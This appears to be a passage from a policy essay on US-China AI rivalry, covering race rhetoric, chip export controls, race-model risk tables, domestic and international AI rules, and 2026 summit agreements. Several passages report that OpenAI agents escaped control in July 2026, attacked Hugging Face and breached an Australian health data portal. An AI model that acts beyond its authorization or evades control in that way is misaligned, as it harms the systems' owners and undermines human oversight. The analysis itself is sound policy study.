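In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The commission has no power to start one, but senior officials under President Biden had similar ideas, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. They became concerned that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its supply of chips. Their concern about lasting dominance matches the survival argument's premise about decisive advantage, and their motive was at least partly defensive.

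The Trump administration talks more openly about dominance. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race to achieve "global dominance in AI". Yet several officials behind this policy did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's senior official for AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country that sells everyone their chips has great influence, but it cannot stop others from building ASI, so this kind of dominance falls well short of a singleton.

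President Trump's own statements are harder to interpret. On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. He did not explain what winning would mean. Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) adds that he called his relationship with China's president, Xi Jinping, great and said that Beijing had been "very fair" in recent years. He did not sound as if he expected China to conquer the United States, but he was not offering China equality either.

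These statements show a strong wish to stay ahead, but not whether it comes from fear or ambition. Either motive would lead to most of the same policies, so officials rarely have to choose between them. An offer of a mutual halt would be a better test, because a state that only feared its rival's dominance should accept a halt it could verify, while a state that wanted to dominate would try to avoid one. As far as the public record shows, neither government has made the other such an offer, although they have agreed to hold talks on AI.

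### What China seems to be doing

American worries about an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. China's later plans are less dramatic. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In its March 2026 five-year plan, China promises to "explore development paths" for AGI but does not commit to any of them. The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

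Public plans would not reveal a secret project, so the way China uses its computing power is better evidence. Transformer finds no government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Investment is also much lower than in the United States. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its public share offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

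Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, told its annual cloud-computing conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was ASI. He described three stages for reaching it, the last of which is AI that improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The speech is evidence against the claim that nobody in China is trying to build ASI. It may have been partly a sales pitch for Alibaba's computing services, but so are many American companies' announcements, and Chinese officials would be unwise to ignore those.

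Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that enlarging language models will be enough. Like Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, he thinks a truly general system must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical reason for China's emphasis on applications. She says China has fewer advanced chips and less capital than the United States, but strong industry and plenty of specialised data. If she is right, China's restraint is partly due to scarcity and might not last if the country had more chips.

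Official statements are reassuring but prove little. In October 2026, after the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry said that the country gave equal weight to development and security and kept AI controllable. Xinhua, a state news agency, reported the statement in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and any government would say the same. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's plans and spending support that conclusion about the present, but they don't rule out a race later.

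### Can talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage misdescribes China and could become self-fulfilling. American officials who believe that China is racing will speed up and try to hold China back, which will give Chinese officials better reason to think that the United States wants to dominate them. If China responds with a crash programme, the Americans who first warned of a race will believe they were right.

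Some evidence suggests that this process is beginning. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the American think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Something similar happened in Washington in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. These are anecdotes, but they show the rivalry weakening people in both countries who might have calmed it.

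*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology companies as power brokers in the rivalry. The Transformer article, which is by one of the co-authors and draws heavily on the paper, traces the companies' use of the story of a race back to at least 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation would let Chinese firms overtake American ones, and opponents of a California safety bill made the same argument in 2024. OpenAI's suggestions to the government for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data,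 to the rivalry.

Companies that want opposite policies both appeal to a race with China. Anthropic has argued that the United States must deny China advanced chips to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race framing as a critical asset for American AI firms because it secures their government's patronage.

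The evidence about lobbying explains why Washington heard so much about a Chinese race, and it is a reason to check the claim carefully. It doesn't show that the claim is false, and the claim still has to be judged on evidence about China, because a company can profit from a correct warning, as arms manufacturers did in the 1930s.

People who find Ó hÉigeartaigh too relaxed worry about how quickly China's plans might change, even if they accept nearly everything he says about its present ones. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that China accounted for more than 70% of the world's AI patent filings and that Huawei's best AI chip was comparable to leading American ones. Patents are a poor measure of ability, but good domestic chips would matter a great deal. A country that builds data centres and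 trains engineers to put AI into its factories acquires most of what it would need for an ASI project. The Chinese government could also probably take control of companies' computers faster than a democracy could.

The history of the Soviet bomb supports this worry. Moscow sped up its project only after Hiroshima and had a working weapon four years later, so an observer who judged Soviet aims by the modest effort of early 1945 would have been badly wrong. But the Soviet Union hurried because the United States had shown what the bomb could do, so the same case also supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that American racing will give China the motive it now lacks. On either reading, it is important to notice early if China's aims change, and a government that assumes they already have will find that harder.

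### Chip controls: defence or containment?

American restrictions on chip exports are the clearest example of a policy that one side calls defensive and the other sees as an attempt to hold it back. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the official purpose was to keep China from getting chips that could help modernise its armed forces. A year later, the United States extended the controls to less capable chips and the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop China from buying through middlemen.

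If Transformer is right that some officials also wanted to prevent China from reaching AGI first, the official purpose was narrower than the real one. In that case, Chinese analysts who suspected a larger aim were partly correct, even if that aim was defensive.

American policy has since tightened and then loosened. In January 2025, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), the outgoing Biden administration announced worldwide restrictions to keep the most advanced AI away from "foreign adversaries". Nvidia replied that the restrictions would do nothing for American security. The Trump administration declined to enforce them, and a year later it relaxed the rules on selling certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences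 would be refused with case-by-case review, and capped sales of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. A government that expected the first country with ASI to rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy so many chips, so this decision is evidence against reading American policy as a determined bid for a singleton.

The rule of 16 November 2026, by contrast, tightened controls. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the new rule closes this gap. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based in China or certain other countries,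 or whose ultimate parent is. Linked data centres count together towards that amount. The requirement can also apply to chips already in place, if a data centre starts renting them to such customers. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because American officials think middlemen there are likely to divert them.

The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for H100s, a company renting that much would need just over a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the limit affects any Chinese company that wants to train large models abroad. Systems that recommend products and posts are exempt, but otherwise the limit depends only on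 who the customer is and how much it rents. This is understandable, since nobody can reliably tell from outside whether a rented chip is being used for a shopping assistant or a weapon. But a Chinese software company with no military connections faces the same limit as one that works for the army, and could understandably consider itself a target of containment.

The rule could have a large effect. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The effect will depend largely on enforcement and on how many licences Washington grants.

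China's foreign ministry responded angrily, calling the rule "economic coercion" and accusing the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the academic Chen Hong described the rule as part of a policy of technological containment driven by American domestic politics and rivalry between departments. His explanation had some basis. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, members of Congress were attacking the Commerce Department for being too lenient, and the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule.

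China's actions were milder. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and it could easily have restricted mineral exports. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to earlier chip controls. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors and military equipment. A truce had suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, and China could have retaliated by letting the suspension end. Eight days after the new American rule, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports.

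A simple spiral model would have predicted retaliation. Chinese officials may have held back partly because they did not see the rule as the decision of a unified, hostile government. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told reporters that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington made up its mind. Xi also has good reason to want calm before the 2027 party congress. This patience may be temporary, and Zhou added that China had many options. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that friendly summits would not change America's choice to engage in strategic competition.

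China describes its export controls much as the United States describes its own. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou says they safeguard national security and help prevent instability. Each government thus regards its own restrictions as protection, and China at least treats American ones as aggression, which fits the pattern Butterfield described.

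The controls may also produce a more capable rival in the long run. The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked whether American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the semiconductor industry over ten years. Weighted by confidence, 63% agreed and 4% disagreed. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, answering a different question in the same poll, said her research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China. Both effects are possible, because a country that cannot buy chips falls behind at first and then has a strong reason to build its own industry. A larger Chinese industry would probably also make an agreement harder to verify, since proposals to count the world's chips depend on a few suppliers making nearly all of them.

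### Does a lead buy caution?

Many supporters of the controls hope the time gained will go towards safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent advocate of the view that a secure lead lets the leader be careful. Aschenbrenner made the same argument about a two-year lead.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that denying China millions of chips might leave only the United States and its allies with the most capable models, at least for a while, and that this temporary lead might last. This comes close to the defensive case for a singleton, though a group of allies would hold the advantage instead of one state.

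*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's essay of September 2026, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety measures could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, it lists three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Amodei's call for a slowdown is consistent with his support for export controls, because the controls would provide the time that a slowdown uses up.

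Trump's reply the next day exposed a weakness in this plan. He agreed that the United States was ahead and gave that as a reason not to slow down. A country that is ahead can slow down with less risk, but a government that values the lead for its own sake will not want to give it up. Even a willing government would have to decide how much to give up, and if China is only six months behind, a six-month pause would eliminate the whole lead.

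The other objection is about how the country that is behind would respond. Under the entente strategy as Transformer describes it, authoritarian countries would have to either become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's economic benefits or face a superior AI-equipped military. Mearsheimer counts the independence of a state's political order as part of its survival. By that definition, the Chinese Communist Party would regard the offer as a threat to China's survival, even if Amodei meant it generously. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects a "cornered China" to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In the race models, a hostile laggard may also gamble on a system it does not understand or, as in Subversion, race because the leader has paused.

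Armstrong and colleagues' model allows a rough comparison of the two effects. When both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so that the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Export controls then increase the lead to 0.3, but may also make the follower more hostile:

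| Follower's enmity after the controls | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4 (unchanged)** | 0.75 | 25% |
| **0.5** | 0.6 | 40% |
| **0.6** | 0.5 | 50% |
| **0.8** | 0.375 | about 63% |

In this model the controls reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Amodei could be right if the follower hardly resents the lead, and his critics could be right if the follower sees it as a threat to its existence. The effect of the controls should therefore depend partly on what the leader offers with them, such as a share of the benefits that does not depend on a change of government.

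Nobody has measured how much export controls have raised Chinese enmity. Beijing's restraint in November 2026 suggests that the increase has been tolerable so far, but that was a decision about trade and reveals little about how carefully Chinese laboratories test their models. Their care matters more than the table implies, because a follower's system might also escape control. If the controls made Chinese developers cut corners, everyone could be in more danger even as American developers became more careful.

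## What has the rivalry done to AI rules so far?

If fear of a rival makes states less careful, it should have weakened their AI laws and blocked agreements between them. American officials have often cited competition with China as a reason to avoid rules. Several governments, including China's, have made rules anyway, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed on slightly more than they had before.

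### Washington's case against rules

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI, and told officials to undo earlier measures that conflicted with that policy.

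Neither step mentioned China by name. Trump made the appeal to a rival explicit in December 2025, in an executive order against state AI laws. He said that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy, and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, has made the same argument in stronger terms. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). This is close to the premise that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage. An official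 who believes that premise should be willing to take considerable risks to avoid coming second.

In September, Trump himself rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead and should stay there. Shortly afterwards he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to an Axios report of 14 September. On 19 November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, as Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports.

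It is hard to tell how much of this deregulation is driven by fear of China. The Trump administration has also cut rules in many industries that have nothing to do with China, and the AI companies that lobbied against regulation had long found the Chinese threat a useful argument. The administration relaxed its limits on selling chips to China in January 2026, which would be odd if the rivalry were its only concern. The argument is also useful in domestic politics. ChinaTechNews.com notes that Trump has aimed his warnings about China largely at people who want to slow AI down or restrict the building of data centres.

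In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, although its supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back against China. State lawmakers, who used to offer tax breaks to attract data centres, are now introducing restrictions on them at a record pace because of electricity bills, water use and noise. In Pennsylvania, developers who want state permits must make legally binding commitments on matters such as energy costs and the environment. Voters seem to give less weight to a threat from China when meeting it raises their own electricity bills. Few of these lawmakers are thinking about ASI, but a state that holds up a data centre may slow AI development more than one that asks for a safety report.

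Federal policy also includes some oversight. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration proposed that government experts evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing. Both measures let the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

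### A pledge with a new condition

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It rewrote the policy containing this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

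Anthropic's caution now depends on its lead, much as the leader's does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a company that is behind or in a close race has no significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same condition, the promise would usually apply to no one. Anthropic's change is still understandable, because a pause by one of several nearly equal companies would mostly hand the lead to the others.

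The competitors that could overtake Anthropic soonest are American, so this case is better evidence about companies than about states. But the two kinds of rivalry are connected. An American law could solve the problem of competition between American companies by making them all slow down together, so that none would lose ground to the rest. The usual objection is that Chinese companies would not have to obey it. Rivalry between states can therefore make companies less careful by blocking such a law, even when no Chinese company is close behind.

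### Rules that passed anyway

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law. Since August 2025, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ operations have generally had to assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents to European authorities. The EU has since postponed other parts of the law. Companies whose AI helps make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, were supposed to meet strict requirements from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the deadlines for these high-risk uses are now December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment tightened the law in one respect, by banning AI-generated intimate imagery.

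Economic rivalry played some part in the delay. European governments worried that heavy compliance costs would leave their companies behind American and Chinese ones, and make Europe poorer and more dependent. Hardly anyone suggested that Europe was about to win or lose a race to ASI. The survival argument does not cover fear of economic decline, though that fear may weaken just as many rules as fear for survival does.

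A California law on the most advanced AI models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, after a campaign in which opponents warned about China. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. Both states have gone ahead despite the federal task force. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress to override these laws.

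China regulated generative AI before any of them. Since August 2023, companies offering such services to the Chinese public have had to follow the government's limits on content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. Rules on human-like AI companions followed in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable some of their products because of them.

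This weakens the argument that the United States cannot risk having rules because China has none. However, much of what China regulates is speech, which the Communist Party would want to control whether or not AI was dangerous. The 2023 measures also do not apply to models that a company never offers to the public, however capable they are, and a race to ASI would probably center on such models.

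Apart from China's limits on content, nearly all the laws on this list require developers to test, label, disclose or report. None of them limits how capable a model may become or how soon a company may build the next one. Rivalry is one possible explanation, since a government afraid of falling behind would object most to rules that slow development. But companies would fight limits on speed even if countries weren't rivals, and legislators may not have believed such limits were needed.

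### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. They accepted that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but took on no obligations. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should meet to discuss AI.

That meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. Both countries' attendance at Bletchley had been encouraging, but Geneva was a better guide to what they would do when they had to discuss something specific.

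The one concrete result of those years came in Lima in November 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up almost nothing, since no general in either country was asking to give that decision to a computer, and neither side offered a way to verify compliance. But the statement put on record a limit that both accepted, which a later government would find a little embarrassing to violate.

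The summits that began at Bletchley continued in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He directed most of the speech at European regulation, and also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. China signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not. The declaration was so vague that refusing to sign it made little practical difference, but the American tone had changed sharply since Bletchley, 15 months earlier.

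### The dialogue and the incident channel

OpenAI lost control of agents in July 2026, which had made accidents harder to dismiss by the time Xi visited Washington in late September. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before the visit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. The presidents were further apart at the summit, where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of their talks, which Stan (2026) describes in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

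They nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House also expected the next exchange "by November", and the State Council "in November". These differences are small, since the two governments' accounts of the same meeting often hardly overlap. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

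Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

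Some analysts have suggested details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two presidents.

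Triolo also says that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn its rival about an incident it has not heard of. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the probable source. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing in that first week, when Beijing would most have wanted information.

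An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its electricity grid and thinks there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that an American government behind a deliberate attack would falsely report an accident half the time, and otherwise keep quiet. The table gives the chance that China should then assign to an attack:

| How often the US government reports a real accident in time | If it reports an accident | If it stays silent |
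|---|---|---|
| **Always** | 18% | 100% |
| **60% of the time** | 26% | 35% |

In the second row, China learns almost nothing from the channel, because silence is nearly as likely to mean ignorance as guilt. The first row is better, but if China believed that Washington always reported accidents, one unreported accident would look like proof of an attack.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article is quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction because it is currently unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking. A phone call alone would not be enough, since an attacker could make the same call. The caller would have to hand over evidence, such as logs of what the AI agent did, and those might reveal how the system works. Triolo therefore expects that how long the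 channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, the same trade-off between transparency and security that has stopped many arms agreements.

The precedents are mixed. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and both had good reason to want the promise kept. But hotlines are least reliable in the kind of crisis governments install them for. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

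In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

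Testing is the most useful item on his list. If each side learned how the other looks for dangerous behaviour, both might catch problems they now miss, and officials would learn whether they had the same worries. A mutual pause in a trust dilemma depends on that kind of shared understanding, which the September texts did nothing to create.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi made the unusually friendly gesture of welcoming Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

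In public, Trump had warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi had called for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day, Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says he considered this among the main achievements of the trip.

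The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian news report from HotNews.ro, gives a longer summary of the Chinese text, in which Xi also calls for more communication and coordination to that end but doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the promise is weak because only the American side has put it into words.

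Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. A rule covering any military decision would affect air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles because people are too slow to aim them. A rule covering major military actions would exempt these defences and probably most drones. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Harack and colleagues had rated agreements on AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify. An inspector would probably struggle to tell from outside whether an officer had made a decision or merely pressed a button when the computer suggested it.

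On 20 November Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super", and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American radio network NPR, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. One day earlier he had denounced globalist regulation, and two months earlier he had said that AI needed no guardrail but a good president. The statements are easier to reconcile than they look, since a deal between two leaders involves no international body. But "joint guardrails" may also have been a grander name for what Bessent had described the same day.

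The presidents discussed AI, and China said afterwards that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on it. This could count as the dialogue's promised November round, but the reports from Shenzhen do not describe the session Bessent had expected ten days earlier, in which specialists would compare testing methods.

The next chance to settle the details was a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Officials had already left it a heavy agenda, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of each country's goods and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

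### What each side has given up

The measures under discussion differ greatly in what they would cost:

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Cost to the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks on risks and benefits** | Agreed in September | Officials' time |
| **Channel for AI incidents** | Agreed in September, without a published definition of an incident | Admitting failures, and perhaps revealing how they happened |
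| **Exchange of testing methods** | Expected by Bessent | Some help to the rival, and hints about one's own systems |
| **Human involvement in major military actions** | An agreement according to Bessent; China mentions only human control in general | Little, as long as nobody can check |
| **"Joint guardrails"** | Announced by Trump without details | Unknown |
| **A slower pace of development** | Not agreed | For the United States, part of its lead; for China, the chance to catch up |

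States agree less often on AI rules that require more of them, and they have not agreed on any that would change who is ahead. Trump has refused to slow down. China has called for safeguards and human control, but its stated policy of giving equal weight to development and security is not an offer to slow down either. Both states can easily support human control, because a state can keep a person in charge of every system it has while building more powerful ones as fast as it can.

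Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may have been close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. He said the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Neither position encourages restraint, since a freeze would leave China in second place and an equal limit would require the United States to give up what Trump says he values most.

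Kyle Chan agrees that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks. A lead may therefore help diplomacy at the start and obstruct it later, because a leader who feels safe has little reason to agree to anything beyond talks.

Shenzhen was a small test of McGuire's judgement, and the result fits it fairly well. The reported understanding on military decisions extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other uses of force, which goes further than what was agreed in September. But it is still near the end of the table for agreements that require little of either government. If the two governments ever wrote real joint guardrails, that would count against his judgement.

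The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed a minimum framework that could survive competition. The proposal is based on McGuire's facts but is slightly more hopeful. If the two countries will compete whatever happens, they can still choose a few arrangements that neither will be tempted to abandon in their next dispute. The incident channel is an obvious candidate, because a government benefits from learning that an intrusion was an accident even when it dislikes the country responsible. A limit on the pace of development would be a poor candidate, because the temptation to break it grows with the rivalry.

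Some evidence already suggests that minimal cooperation on AI can survive the rivalry. *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, in The Business Times, reports that under the two countries' trade truce, Washington had agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States restricted China's access to rented chips anyway. The meeting went ahead, AI stayed on the agenda, and Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. In Geneva two and a half years earlier, American restrictions had been one of the main things the Chinese wanted to raise complaints about.

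### Thaw, scare or lead?

It is hard to tell from the events of 2026 whether rivalry prevents cooperation. Relations between the leaders improved and some cooperation followed, but several other things happened at the same time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The United States tightened its chip controls, which should have made agreement harder. American officials also believed they had a comfortable lead.

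The evidence suggests that the AI accidents mattered to the agreements. Trump and Xi created a channel for AI incidents in a year full of them, and the first example that Triolo gave of its use closely resembles what OpenAI's agents had done. If personal warmth had been the main cause, one might have expected them to agree on whatever was easiest to announce, as they did with tariffs and farm goods. Trump was also worried about the technology itself, which he thought may be "too super." NPR adds that he was under pressure at home from a growing number of technical outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Still, the accidents might not have been enough by themselves, since the same incidents in the middle of the 2025 trade war might have produced only accusations.

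It is also doubtful that the thaw did much to reduce enmity in the race models' sense, since two presidents can like each other while their governments fear coming second. Bessent helped to negotiate the incident channel in the same month that he said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In Shenzhen he praised the understanding on military AI but also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments agreed on precautions that left the pace of AI development unchanged, but not on the pace itself, which is roughly what the models would predict if enmity stayed high because the stakes did.

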